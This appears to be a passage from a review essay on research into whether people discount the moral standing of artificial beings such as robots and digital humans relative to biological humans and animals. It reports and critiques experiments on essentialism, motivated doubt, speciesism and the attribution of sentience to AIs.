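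The view makes its clearest prediction about people who fully accept the stated capacities. These people should give Beth full weight whether they scale concern by probability or apply a threshold. So participants who put the suffering slider at 100 for a digital human, and assume no other difference between her and a biological human, should also put the harm slider at 100. The gap should vanish among them, and people like David, who grants that Beth suffers exactly as Anna does but still answers 40, should be rare.

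## The view that the artificial label itself produces the doubt

Clara's doubt doesn't clear her of substratism if it comes from a bias against machines. De Freitas and colleagues think such doubt often does. They argue that people deny robots humanlike capacities partly because they want to favour their own species, and that they deny more when they have a use for the robots. Low ratings of Beth's feelings would then be part of how people devalue her.

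One of the co-authors, Schmitt, had raised a similar possibility in *Speciesism* (2020), suggesting that even perfect robots might face a bias that would slow their adoption as sales staff and chatbots. This bias differs from the one *Substratism* measures, which David shows even though he grants Beth a full mental life. De Freitas and colleagues are interested in people who never grant her one.

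Proponents of this view offer two reasons why the word "robot" might have this effect. The first is essentialism, the tendency to think that members of a category share a hidden inner nature. An exact copy of a painting can seem to lack something the original has, and a robot exactly like a human might seem deficient in the same way. The second is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. Meat eaters, for example, tend to play down the minds of the animals they eat. Someone who wants robots to do unpleasant work could ease the same discomfort by deciding that robots don't mind.

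Essentialism is a way of thinking about categories and need not involve any wish to exploit robots, whereas dissonance involves a motive. Evidence that the artificial label lowers people's estimates of a robot's mind therefore does not show that they lower those estimates because doing so suits them.

### One photograph, two labels

In several of the six studies, the researchers showed participants photographs of real humans and told some participants they were looking at a robot. In Study 1, participants rated how creeped out, uneasy and unnerved they would feel with the person or robot shown, and the researchers turned the answers into a comfort score. Study 2 had 301 participants in three groups, two of which saw the same photograph of a woman. One group read that she worked in a pharmacy, and the other that she was an advanced robot working there. In Study 3, 201 people saw a woman in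 a health-and-wellness store, and some read that she was a robot "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way".

| Study | Average rating, from 0 to 10 | "Human" | "Perfect robot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comfort interacting | 7.01 | 5.67 |
| 2 | Comfort shopping there | 9.11 | 5.35 |
| 2 | Has consciousness and a soul | 8.60 | 1.68 |
| 3 | Service evaluation | 6.83 | 5.27 |
| 3 | Has consciousness, a soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning | 7.01 | 1.72 |
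| 5 | Service evaluation | 6.44 | 5.67 |

Because the photographs were the same, a human-like face or body can't explain the differences. Random assignment also makes it very likely that the label caused them. The label had a large effect on perceived mind. In Study 2, it lowered ratings of consciousness and a soul by nearly seven points out of ten.

Looking human and being called advanced did little to raise the perfect robot's rating for consciousness and a soul. The third group in Study 2 saw Erica, a real robot that is easy to recognise as one, and rated her 0.90. The perfect robot scored 1.68, less than a point higher, although participants were noticeably more comfortable with it (5.35 against 3.92).

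In Study 5, one group evaluated an employee whom they believed to be human, then learned that the employee was a perfectly humanlike robot and answered the same questions again. Their second evaluation averaged 5.53, not detectably different from the 5.67 average among participants who knew from the start. Participants seem to have reclassified the employee as soon as they learned the truth, although De Freitas and colleagues had thought that first judging the employee as a person might weaken the distinction between human and robot.

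Two days earlier, the same participants had filled in a version of the Speciesism Scale with "robots" in place of "animals". Among the 65% who scored above 4.4 on its 11-point range, those who saw the robot gave evaluations 1.27 points lower than those who saw the human. Among the rest, there was no significant difference. This suggests that the label's effect depends on how strongly people favour humans. But the pattern did not appear in the group that learned the truth late, and the researchers suggest that the unpleasant surprise may have lowered everyone's evaluations. As with the earlier substratism scale, people could also score high just because they doubted that robots have feelings. And participants were evaluating the service, so the result doesn't show that high scorers attributed less of a mind to the robot.

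### What comfort can tell us about moral standing

None of these four studies measured how wrong people thought it would be to harm the robot, and comfort is a poor substitute for that judgment. A shopper may be comfortable with a self-service till and think it has no moral standing, or feel uneasy around a stranger whom it would obviously be wrong to hurt. A robot that looks exactly like a person might also make people uneasy because they fear deception.

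The researchers chose shops because biological origin should be largely irrelevant there, unlike in childcare or friendship, so a preference for the human would be harder to justify. That is reasonable for a study of customers, but it means the numbers in the table don't estimate the total substrate penalty, T, which is a gap in moral judgments.

The ratings of consciousness and the other mental qualities bear more directly on the explanations of T because they show how much a label can change the capacities people believe a being has. What the researchers told participants weakens this evidence.

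### Promises about behaviour

Study 3 described the robots as indistinguishable from humans, explaining that they would look and move like humans, pass as human in long conversations and do everything human employees can do at work. All of this concerns appearance and behaviour. A participant could believe every word and still rate the robot 1.72 for consciousness, soul, empathy and meaning without contradicting anything she had read, except perhaps the phrase "in every way". The description in Study 2 was even less detailed, mentioning only helping customers, answering questions and working as a cashier.

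For this reason, De Freitas and colleagues go too far in concluding that they held capabilities constant between the robots and the humans. They held outward abilities constant, but participants had to infer whether the robots also had the inner ones, and had reasonable grounds to infer that they did not. Caviola describes what the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the gaming problem. Pain is usually the best explanation when an animal flinches and cries out, but when a machine trained to imitate people does the same, imitation explains the behaviour just as well. Telling participants that a robot can pass as human therefore gives them rather little evidence that it has feelings.

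Some philosophers would go further and say that the word "robot" is good evidence of an absent mind. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) rejects the idea that consciousness is the output of a computation. It argues that a conscious subject must maintain its own boundary, as a living organism does. An AI has no such boundary, because it is continuous with its hardware and the power grid, and people decide where to draw the line around it. The argument belongs to a version of idealism that few participants are likely to hold. But someone who accepted it would rate the robot's consciousness near zero even if she had nothing to gain from robots and no fondness for humans. Because her criterion would be the self-maintained boundary rather than chemistry, a very different kind of machine might in principle meet it.

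De Freitas and colleagues also expected people to deny robots mainly intangible qualities, since it is hard to justify denying a robot something that everybody can see it has. In a preliminary study, 98 people rated how tangible eight qualities are, and placed consciousness, a soul, empathy, the ability to experience meaning and the contemplation of one's own existence on the intangible side. The prediction is plausible, but people with honest doubts would mostly doubt the same qualities, because watching a robot work reveals little about whether it is conscious.

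In the experiments with Emma, an AI colleague, participants read that she had real feelings but still rated her below an ant. Their ratings could reflect essentialism, a motive to favour humans or a considered view that AIs cannot feel.

### Does biology explain the effect in Study 3?

In Study 3, De Freitas and colleagues asked participants to rate how far the woman was a "living organism" and a "biological being". Participants gave her 7.62 when she was labeled human and 0.95 when she was labeled a robot. The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate a chain in which the label affects this rating, the rating affects perceived mental qualities, and those qualities affect the evaluation of service.

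The robot label lowered evaluations by 1.56 points when the model left out the two mediating variables. With both included, the label's remaining effect was 0.19 points and not statistically significant (p = .706). On its face, this means the label mattered only because participants thought the robot was not alive and so lacked the mental qualities.

But the "living organism" measure is almost the same as the label. The researchers told one group that the woman was a robot and then asked whether she was a biological being, so any participant who had paid attention would answer according to the text. Including that answer in the model leaves little for the label to explain, whatever the reason for the lower evaluations. The effect could have shrunk in much the same way if people had rated the robot lower because they feared for human jobs. The estimate of the whole chain is also very imprecise,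 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 2.33.

Study 2 avoids this problem because its only mediating variable was the rating of consciousness and a soul. That rating accounted for an estimated 2.41 points of the 3.76-point gap in comfort, or about 64%. But among participants who had seen one of the two robots, it was only weakly related to comfort (r = 0.18). Much of the relationship across the whole sample may just reflect humans' high scores on both measures.

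### Robots in radioactive mines

Study 6 provides the best evidence that people deny capacities when it suits them, and is the only one of the six studies that measured moral concern. The researchers recruited 600 people and excluded 81 who failed a comprehension check, leaving 519. All participants read that humans had created a robot indistinguishable from humans "both physically and mentally", and watched a video in which an AI-generated avatar introduced itself as the robot.

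The researchers then divided the participants into three groups. The first learned nothing about the robots' death. The second read that the robots' components wear out over time, as human bodies do, until the robots die. The third read that the robots work in radioactive mines too dangerous for humans, where radiation damage kills them early. The researchers included the second group to check whether the mere mention of death changes people's answers.

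Participants rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 0 to 100. Three statements were about the ability to comprehend harm, such as whether the robot would understand when someone was harming it. Four were about moral concern, such as whether it would be wrong to harm the robot, exploit it or let it die when this could be avoided.

| What participants read | Ability to comprehend harm | Moral concern |
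|---|---|---|
| No mention of death | 47.21 | 51.14 |
| Natural wear and death | 48.58 | 49.49 |
| Death from hazardous work | 40.05 | 35.32 |

Mentioning natural death made no significant difference. Describing the hazardous work lowered the robot's perceived ability to comprehend harm by 7 to 9 points and moral concern for it by 14 to 16. The study was preregistered, and the results matched its main prediction. Participants therefore formed different beliefs about the robot's mind depending on how humans were using it, even though its stated mental capacities were the same.

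The drop in concern is about twice as large as the drop in perceived comprehension. In the mediation analysis, lower comprehension ratings accounted for 4.17 points of the 15.82-point difference in concern from the group that read nothing about death (roughly a quarter), and 4.96 points of the 14.17-point difference from the group with natural wear (roughly a third). The lower ratings therefore did not account for most of the drop in concern. Participants may have cared less about the robots for some other reason, for example because robots in the mines spare human miners.

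The lower comprehension ratings could also have an innocent explanation. A company that designs robots to die in mines has no obvious reason to make them aware of harm, and good reasons not to. Participants might infer that these particular robots lack this awareness, despite the general statement that they are mentally like humans. They would then be drawing a conclusion from the description of the work rather than making excuses for it. Participants also had little to excuse. Meat eaters benefit from the animals whose minds they play down, but nothing in the text suggested that participants in Study 6 benefited from the mines.

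Even without the mines, participants rated the robot's comprehension of harm at only about 47 out of 100. If the motive to justify hazardous work moves this rating by eight points, something else must explain the rest of the gap from the top of the scale. It might be ordinary doubt, or a standing motive to favour humans that is present in all three groups. Study 6 can't distinguish these explanations or provide an estimate of T, because its participants judged only robots.

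### When harm makes a robot seem more able to suffer

*Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with 429 and 677 participants. Participants read about a robot named George, whose caretaker either oiled its circuits or stabbed its sensors with a scalpel. In both experiments, those who read about the stabbing rated George slightly more capable of feeling pain. In the second, when George was described as able to detect and show emotions, the average rating on a seven-point scale was 2.73 after the stabbing and 2.14 after the oiling. Ratings were low in every group. The increase is evidence against the idea that people generally protect themselves by denying the minds of mistreated robots, since that would lower the ratings.

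The difference is probably in who benefits. Dr. Richardson acts out of envy in the first experiment and boredom in the second, and readers have no reason to take his side. The robots in the mines do dangerous work humans would otherwise have to do. This fits the idea that people deny that others have minds when doing so benefits them, though the two sets of experiments differ in many other ways.

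Wieringa and colleagues also reported a sign of denial. Among participants who gave the same pain rating, those who had read about the abuse rated George's mind in general a little lower (by 0.18 and 0.21 points). The researchers suggest that this could reflect an attempt to justify the harm, a more reflective second thought or a reaction to feeling unnerved, and say they cannot tell from their data which it is. The difference may also simply result from comparing people who gave the same pain rating. If the abuse raises pain ratings slightly and leaves all other ratings unchanged, a reader who gives George a 3 for pain after reading about the abuse would have given him a little less without it. Her other ratings will match that lower figure, so they will be lower than those of someone who gave him a 3 without reading about the abuse. The overall effect of the abuse on perceived mind was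 close to zero in both experiments, as expected under this explanation.

Money provides a more direct motive, as in the game in which participants could earn more by harming an AI. In a similar game described in *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 Americans harmed the AI in only 1.4 of three rounds on average. In the game that Caviola reports, the average rating of the AI's capacity to suffer rose slightly during play, although participants had a motive to lower it. But the ratings began so low that they could not fall much, and the average could hide a decline among those who chose the money.

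Motives can also lead people to attribute more mind to a machine. Dreksler and colleagues review research finding that lonely people are more inclined to see humanlike qualities in nonhuman things, and that people attribute more mind to a robot when they are trying to predict or explain what it does. If wishes shape these judgments, the direction of the effect should depend on the wish. A lonely reader who imagined Beth as a friend might overestimate her feelings, and D, the part of the gap that comes from unequal beliefs, would then be too small for that reader.

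### Whether removing the doubt also removes the bias

If some doubt is motivated, D has two parts:

D = Dₑ + Dₘ

Dₑ is the part of the gap that comes from doubt a person would have even if she had no stake in the answer, and Dₘ is the part that comes from wanting the artificial being to count for less. Suppose a third participant, Helen, has a firm that plans to rent out digital workers. She weighs equal suffering equally, so her pure penalty is zero. Like Clara, she thinks there is a 40% chance that Beth feels anything, so she gives Anna 100 and Beth 40. Without the business interest, she would put the chance at 90% and give Beth 90. Of her 60-point gap, 10 points are therefore ordinary doubt (Dₑ) and 50 are motivated (Dₘ).

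Suppose an experimenter convinces both women that Beth certainly suffers. Both raise Beth's score to 100, and the gap disappears. For Clara, this corrects a misleading impression, because her original gap did not reflect how she values artificial beings. For Helen, it removes the effect of her bias along with her doubt. The experimenter would be right that Helen's pure penalty is zero but wrong to conclude that she treats biological and artificial beings alike.

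Employers can discriminate in the same way. An employer might hire any woman he considered competent but underrate every woman he interviews. He will look fair to a researcher who compares only candidates he rated equally, because the comparison holds fixed the ratings, where the discrimination occurs.

Whether to remove the doubt therefore depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know whether people discount suffering they accept as real should remove all the doubt, since P measures that discounting. One who wants to predict how people would treat machines that really did suffer should leave it in, because people would still have their doubts, including the convenient ones. Measuring bias in a broad sense requires P + Dₘ, and therefore a way to separate the two kinds of doubt. Researchers can separate them by varying what participants stand to gain while giving them all the same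 information about the being. Study 6 varied how the robots were used, but the description of that use also gave participants information about the robots. Randomly giving some participants a financial stake in digital workers, after everyone had read the same text, would come closer to separating the two.

In Study 4, De Freitas and colleagues tried to reduce the doubt directly. They showed 200 people a video in which a professor argued either that robots could have conscious minds as humans do, or that they could not, and then asked them to write about why the arguments were likely true. Belief that robots could eventually have conscious minds then averaged 6.36 out of 10 among those who had heard the case for robot minds and 3.02 among those who had heard the case against. All participants next saw a picture of the robot Erica. The first group expected to be more comfortable in a store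 with such a robot (5.11 against 3.88) and were more interested in having one as a companion (3.50 against 1.87). They also felt more strongly that such robots blur the line between humans and machines.

The change in belief is hard to reconcile with the idea that people's doubts are wholly motivated, because participants came to accept robot minds even though this made robots seem a greater threat to human distinctiveness. But writing in support of a view may lead people to report more agreement than they feel. The researchers also donated a dollar on behalf of each participant, who chose between an organisation described as working to advance humanlike robots and one described as working to prevent them. Among those who had heard the case for robot minds, 50% chose the first organisation, compared with 40% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study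 included no human employee for comparison, so it is unknown how much of the gap between robot and human the lecture closed. The averages could also be the same whether the lecture changed everyone's beliefs a little or changed those of people like Clara a lot and people like Helen hardly at all.

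## The view that people favour humans, whatever other beings are made of

Clara doubts that machines can feel, David discounts their feelings, and Helen has a business reason to deny them. Frank, a fourth imaginary participant, has no particular attitude to machines. He accepts that Beth suffers exactly as Anna does and doesn't mind that she runs on chips, but he sends the firefighter to Anna because Anna is human. He would also choose Anna over a chimpanzee or a visitor from another planet. If most participants are like Frank, the difference in how they treat humans and artificial beings has little to do with what the artificial beings are made of.

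Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, call this attitude moral anthropocentrism, the view that people may, or even must, put humans before other animals when their interests conflict. One experiment they review suggests that people distinguish sharply between humans and other animals. The 918 participants read that a virus threatened 100 individuals, and that scientists could develop a vaccine only by fatally infecting 10 healthy members of the same species. On a scale from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right), participants rated this 2.85 on average for humans, 4.33 for pandas and 4.85 for pigs. The kind of animal mattered much less than whether the victims were human. If anything, participants were more willing to sacrifice chimpanzees than squirrels, which is odd if they were ranking species by intelligence.

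Still, humans differ from all these animals in ability as well as species. To find out which difference matters, researchers have to invent non-humans with human abilities.

### Chimpanzees with the same abilities as humans

In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) recruited 2,217 Americans for six studies and analysed the answers of 1,919. In Study 1a, participants read about scientists studying how chimpanzees and cognitively impaired humans solve puzzles. Some members of each group had lower mental capacities, acting mostly on impulse and lacking self-awareness. Others had higher capacities, including some language, basic planning, and feelings such as grief and guilt. The text stressed that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had "the exact same mental capacities", and that all of them could suffer equally.

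Participants then rated the mental capacities of each kind of being from 0 to 100. The researchers had decided in advance to exclude anyone who rated chimpanzees 5 or more points below humans at the same level, which removed 41 of the 296 recruits. They reasoned that rating an animal's mind lower can itself be a way of devaluing the animal, and they wanted the judgments of people who accepted that the minds were equal. The rule therefore excludes both people like Helen and people like Clara. It did not apply to ratings of the capacity to suffer, but the results followed the same pattern when the researchers also excluded people who rated chimpanzees lower on suffering, and when they excluded nobody.

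The remaining participants chose who should get a single dose of life-saving medicine. They could also answer that saving either was equally right, and offering this option may affect how many people choose the human. In Study 1b, 253 participants made the same kind of choice, but they first read about technologies for enhancing the mind, and some of the chimpanzees had abilities equal to or greater than those of a typical human.

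| Study | Who needs the medicine | Human first | Equally right | Chimpanzee first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Human and chimpanzee, both with lower capacities | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
| 1a | Human and chimpanzee, both with higher capacities | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| 1a | Human with lower capacities, chimpanzee with higher | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
| 1b | Equal capacities | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
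| 1b | Chimpanzee with the greater capacities | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

In Study 1a, more than three-quarters of the people who accepted that the minds were equal still put the human first. If unequal abilities fully explained the preference, nearly all of them should have chosen "equally right". Abilities also mattered, since the preference for the human weakened as the chimpanzee's mental capacities increased. When the chimpanzee had the greater capacities in Study 1b, the share choosing the human was not significantly different from half.

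The result also holds outside the United States. Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, told participants that a magical snowfall had long ago made some people and monkeys much smarter and others much less smart. Participants then chose whom to save from two sinking boats. The researchers scored saving the person as −1, being unable to decide as 0, and saving the monkey as 1. When the person and the monkey were equally smart, the average was −0.62 among 64 American adults and −0.60 among 91 Spanish adults. When the monkey was smarter than any person, the averages were −0.20 and −0.09, much closer to neutral.

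Children aged 6 to 10 leaned far less towards the person, averaging −0.14 in the United States and −0.18 in Spain when both beings were equally smart. The preference for humans therefore seems to grow with age, though the children took part by video call or in person, and the American adults online.

The experiments on species do not prove that people favour humans only because of their species. Participants may have assumed that a human would live longer than a chimpanzee, or would leave behind a family who would grieve more. Caviola, Wilks and colleagues list lifespan and wellbeing among the factors they did not account for. The experiments on substrate have the same weakness.

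### Aliens with minds like ours

Some philosophers think a being's moral status depends on the abilities typical of its species. This would explain why humans with severe cognitive disabilities have full moral status, and why a single brilliant chimpanzee might not. If ordinary people think this way, Studies 1a and 1b would not show that they favour humans simply for being human, because even the cleverest chimpanzee in those studies belonged to a species with modest abilities.

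In Study 2, Caviola and colleagues tested this idea by asking 559 participants about either monkeys or an invented extraterrestrial species, the Atlans. One group read that typical Atlans have complex language, advanced thoughts and politics, as humans do. A second group read that typical Atlans have only basic mental capacities, and a third read about monkeys. All three groups also learned about unusual individuals with abilities well above or below the norm for their species, and then chose between humans and non-humans at both levels of ability.

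Averaged over the four choices between a human and a non-human, 55.1% put the human before members of the advanced alien species, 36.4% would flip a coin, and 8.6% put the alien first. For the alien species with basic minds, 60.2% put the human first, which was not significantly different. For monkeys, 85.3% put the human first and 8.4% would flip a coin. Whether the alien species typically had advanced or basic minds made no detectable difference, so it cannot explain why people put humans first.

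The 55.1% combines choices between beings with equal abilities and choices in which one side had the better mind. On the seven-point scale, where 4 meant flipping a coin and lower numbers favoured the human, the average was 3.09 when an advanced human faced an advanced Atlan from the advanced species. When a human with basic abilities faced an advanced Atlan, it was 4.03, almost exactly neutral. So people mildly favoured the human over an equally advanced alien, and a better mind could cancel that preference. Participants did not rate the minds of the individuals in these dilemmas, so some of the preference could come from doubt about the aliens' abilities.

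### Favouring one's own kind and ranking humans highest

Frank could save Anna for two reasons. He may think everyone should put their own species first, as parents put their own children first. Caviola and colleagues call this species-relativism. Or he may think humans are worth more than other beings, whoever is choosing. The researchers call this pro-human species-absolutism.

The difference matters a great deal for the total substrate penalty. A mother who rescues her own child from a fire doesn't believe the neighbour's child has lower moral standing. If Frank saves Anna in the same spirit, his choice shows loyalty but not how much Beth's interests count for her own sake. A forced choice would then produce a gap even among people who think Anna and Beth have equal moral standing.

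Researchers can separate the two reasons by changing the rescuer. A relativist would expect a chimpanzee to save chimpanzees, while an absolutist would expect even a chimpanzee to save humans. In Study 3a, an accident had trapped some humans and chimpanzees of comparable ability in a research facility, and only one rescuer could bring them food. Given two options, 79% of participants thought a human rescuer should feed the humans, and 60% thought a chimpanzee rescuer should feed the chimpanzees.

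Both attitudes seem to affect the answers. The two percentages should be about the same if everyone were a relativist, and hardly anyone should have told the chimpanzee to feed its own kind if everyone were an absolutist. On a seven-point scale with a neutral midpoint, participants again leaned towards the humans when the rescuer was human (2.90), but were close to neutral when it was a chimpanzee (3.85). The researchers excluded 109 of their 503 recruits for failing an attention or comprehension check, but including them did not change the pattern. The most common mistake on the comprehension check (14%) was to think that the question asked whether a human or a chimpanzee is more moral.

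Study 3b used only beings with advanced minds and added a second alien species, the Bredlans. The 214 participants judged what either a human or an Atlan should do in three dilemmas.

| Who needs help | A human rescuer should | An Atlan rescuer should |
|---|---|---|
| A human or an Atlan | Save the human 55.8%, flip a coin 43.2%, save the Atlan 1.0% | Save the human 13.6%, flip a coin 46.3%, save the Atlan 40.1% |
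| An Atlan or a Bredlan | Save the Atlan 2.9%, flip a coin 95.2%, save the Bredlan 1.9% | Save the Atlan 45.5%, flip a coin 48.2%, save the Bredlan 6.3% |
| A human or a Bredlan | Save the human 48.1%, flip a coin 50.9%, save the Bredlan 1.0% | Save the human 18.2%, flip a coin 71.8%, save the Bredlan 10.0% |

The best test of whether people rank humans highest is the dilemma in which an Atlan must choose between a human and a Bredlan, because the Atlan is related to neither. Most participants (71.8%) told the Atlan to flip a coin, while 18.2% favoured the human and 10.0% the Bredlan, a small but statistically significant difference. When the rescuer was human, about half wanted the rescuer to choose the human over the Bredlan. Much of the preference for humans in these dilemmas therefore seems to be loyalty to one's own kind, though a minority seem to rank humans above everyone else. The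 researchers had expected religious participants to rank humans highest more often, but found no significant association.

Researchers could use the same method for Beth by asking whether an Atlan should save Anna or the computer running Beth. An Atlan owes no loyalty to Anna's species, so a large gap in favour of Anna would be much harder to explain by partiality.

### Monkeys and aliens with similar minds

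Participants in Study 2 treated monkeys considerably worse than aliens, which the researchers had not expected. In Study 4, the researchers compared the two directly among 249 people. Some participants chose whether to help a human or a non-human, and 63.3% put the human before the Atlan and 81.8% before the monkey. Others decided whether to harm the non-human when this was the only way to help a human, and 35.1% would harm the Atlan and 57% the monkey.

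Beliefs about minds do not obviously explain this. On a scale where a typical human was 100, participants rated the mental capacities of a typical Atlan at 43 and those of a typical monkey at 40. They also thought the two were about equally similar to humans, and neither difference was significant. But participants saw the monkey as much more of an animal (6.50 against 4.28 out of 7). The researchers suggest that people may have a specific bias against animals, though they call the finding exploratory. They also note that highly intelligent monkeys may be harder to imagine than highly intelligent aliens.

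The results for chimpanzees and monkeys probably overstate how much people would discount a robot merely for not being human, because a robot is not an animal. The results for aliens are a better guide, and they show a smaller discount. Study 4 also suggests that people can rank one kind of non-human below another even when they see little difference between their minds and presumably picture both as made of flesh. Machines may be another such kind, in which case people might give robots less weight because of unpleasant associations with machines in general, rather than because robots are made of chips.

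### From aliens to artificial beings

None of these studies included an artificial being, so applying them to Beth or a robot takes an argument. An experimenter who compares a human with a robot changes two things at once, because the robot is artificial and is not human either. A capable alien differs from the human mainly in species, at least if participants picture the alien as a living creature. With J as the average judgment of how bad it would be to harm a being, and the same capacities stated for all three, the total penalty splits into two parts:

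T = [J(human) − J(alien)] + [J(alien) − J(robot)] = H + R

H is the penalty for not being human, and R is any further penalty for the robot. In an invented example, participants give the human 100 points, the alien 85 and the robot 40. The robot's total penalty is 60 points, of which H is 15 and R is 45. A researcher who attributed all 60 points to silicon would overstate its effect by at least 15.

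The experiments with Atlans and chimpanzees are good evidence that H is above zero for many people. They measured choices about whom to save, not ratings of harm, but a total penalty measured through such choices divides into the same parts. Anyone who values an alien less for not being human has the same reason to value a robot less, so the gap between humans and robots cannot all be due to material. Since the pure penalty P holds species fixed, a preference for humans is part of D, along with ordinary doubt about the robot's feelings.

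The argument does not show that R is zero. R is also not a pure penalty, because participants may doubt a robot's feelings much more than an alien's. Some researchers have included both robots and aliens in the same experiment to measure R directly.

Several results suggest that R is much bigger than H. In the American survey that asked about both digital humans and chimpanzees, participants rated harming a chimpanzee about 16 points less bad than harming a human, and harming a digital human about 56 points less bad. Even if a preference for humans explained the chimpanzee's entire gap and lowered the digital human's score by the same amount, about 40 points of the digital human's gap would remain. The same participants also doubted that digital humans could suffer, so those 40 points are not necessarily a discount for being made of chips.

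The number of beings that people would trade for one human is also evidence for this. Spanish adults in *Becoming Speciesist* chose between one really smart person and five equally smart monkeys. Their average answer was 0.16, a slight lean towards the monkeys, so as a group they were roughly evenly balanced at five to one. The reported ratio for digital humans is about 1,000 to one. That figure is second-hand, and the monkey average may include some people who would never trade a human for any number of monkeys. But a preference for humans that about five monkeys can offset can hardly explain a ratio of 1,000 by itself.

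Very large ratios do appear for animals when studies don't tell participants that the minds are equal. *Becoming Speciesist* cites earlier research in which most adults would save one human over 100 dogs. This makes it more likely that the ratio for digital humans reflects disbelief that they have the stated mental capacities, though it would also fit participants giving them much less weight because of what they are made of.

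Frank also has no reason to prefer a biological pig to a digital one, or to put animals before AIs as high scorers in *Substratism* tended to do. And if the speciesism and substratism scales both mainly measured a preference for humans, they would probably be similarly related to other prejudices, but they are not.

### Does Beth count as human?

Frank's rule is to save the human, but it is not obvious how it applies to Beth. She has a human mind and a simulated human body, and may remember a human childhood, but she has no cells, no parents and no species in the ordinary biological sense. If Frank counts her as human, his preference gives him no reason to choose Anna over her, and he should flip a coin. If he doesn't, he should treat Beth roughly as he would treat an Atlan. The view that people favour humans therefore makes different predictions about digital humans, depending on how participants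 classify them. It makes a clearer prediction about the perfect robots that De Freitas and colleagues described, because they contrasted those robots with humans throughout.

Participants may also use Beth's material to decide whether she is human. Someone might reason that humans are made of flesh and blood, so Beth is not human and has lower priority. If he would give a flesh-and-blood alien the same low priority, he looks like Frank. But he excludes Beth from humanity only because she is made of chips, and he would save her if she had the same mind in a biological body. His pure penalty would be zero, because the definition holds beliefs about species fixed. This seems to miss something, much as Helen's zero does, because Beth's material is still the reason he doesn't save her.

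Researchers could easily test how often people reason like this. In Study 4, Caviola and colleagues asked participants how similar a typical Atlan is to a human and to what extent it is an animal. The American survey of digital humans had no slider for the extent to which a digital human is a human being. Adding one would let researchers check whether participants who see Beth as human also treat her as Anna's equal.

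## Whether participants can be brought to accept the stated capacities

If everyone fully accepted that Beth suffers as Anna does, Clara would value the two equally and David would still discount Beth. An experimenter who could produce that belief would therefore learn whether Clara or David is more typical. This has proved difficult. Even after reading that experts agreed about Emma's feelings, participants rated her below an ant. Other researchers have tried describing the feelings in detail, describing only behaviour, or telling stories about exact copies of a person. Some have asked children, who doubt robots less than adults do. Most of these researchers were studying other questions and never compared an artificial being with a biological one of equal abilities, but their results still help to judge how much each method changes belief and what else it affects.

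### Describing the feelings in detail

The most direct method is to tell participants that the AI feels and describe how. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, invented Corion, a smart assistant that does calculations, solves problems and summarises information. In the second of their four experiments, 256 American adults read seven facts about Corion and a short story. One group read that Corion had "unlimited sensing capacities" and a wide range of moods and emotions, and that a cool breeze had recently given it intense pleasure. The other group read that Corion had no senses, moods or emotions and felt nothing when the room cooled. Everyone then read about a bad day at work when Corion was blamed for a mistake and had to work overtime.

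Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far Corion had six capacities, such as feeling pain. The average was 69.37 among those who read that Corion was sentient and 6.45 among those who read that it felt nothing, a difference of almost three standard deviations. The sentient Corion's average was also higher than the 53.7 that participants in Allen and Caviola's survey gave digital humans for their capacity to suffer, although the questions were different. The concrete story may have helped, but participants may also have repeated what they had just read without believing it. Those who read that Corion felt nothing accepted this almost completely, while the average among those who read about its rich feelings was about 30 points below the maximum.

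Moral concern changed much less. Participants rated their agreement with two sets of statements on a scale from 1 to 7. On the first set, about fairness to robots and AIs, those who had read about the sentient Corion scored about 0.4 points higher (d = 0.26, a small effect). The second set was about how people may treat robots and AIs, and included the statement that damaging robots without their consent is wrong. Here the difference was about 0.3 points and not quite statistically significant (d = 0.24, p = .054).

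Belief in Corion's feelings rose by 63 points and concern hardly changed. This doesn't refute the view that doubt explains the total penalty, because the moral statements were about robots and AIs in general. Someone can fully accept that Corion suffers and still have no reason to change her mind about the robot that cleans her floor. The researchers did not ask how wrong it would be to harm Corion itself, so the experiment can't test what happens to concern for a being once people believe in its feelings.

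Pauketat and colleagues found clearer but still small effects in two larger experiments, with 741 and 1,451 participants. Sentience accounted for roughly 2% to 4% of the variation in moral concern.

The Corion experiments also show that a text about one capacity can change beliefs about another. In the first experiment, a text about Corion's autonomy raised ratings of its sentience by about 30 points. In the second, a text about its feelings raised ratings of its autonomy by about 37 points, though the text did not concern its independence. When the later experiments described both capacities, the text about sentience had only a small effect on perceived autonomy. Experimenters can therefore limit such unintended inferences by stating the other capacity too, at least for the capacities they think of.

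An experimenter who compared the sentient Corion with Anna would also have to change the description. The details that make Corion's feelings vivid include unlimited senses, which no human has, so the two beings would otherwise not have the same stated capacities.

### Describing what the AI does

A participant who would reject the story about Corion can still accept that a machine behaves as if it felt something, and Ladak and colleagues relied on this in their conjoint experiment. Participants made 13 choices each, which yielded 30,238 descriptions of artificial beings for analysis. The table shows how much nine of the 11 features raised the chance that participants would pick a being as the one more wrong to harm.

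| Feature | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions in others | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Has a human-like body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Behaves autonomously | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |

The comparison for the body is with having no body, and for each of the other features it is between having the feature "to a great extent" and not having it at all.

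Participants may have inferred feelings from behaviour and cared about those feelings, which would explain the large effect of expressing emotions. But they also seem to have chosen partly by good character, since trying to avoid damage, probably the closest of these behaviours to a sign of pain, had only about half the effect of acting on moral judgments. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as threatening and give them moral consideration only if they show good intentions. They also asked 20 new participants to explain their choices, and almost half had picked AIs with features that made them seem more human.

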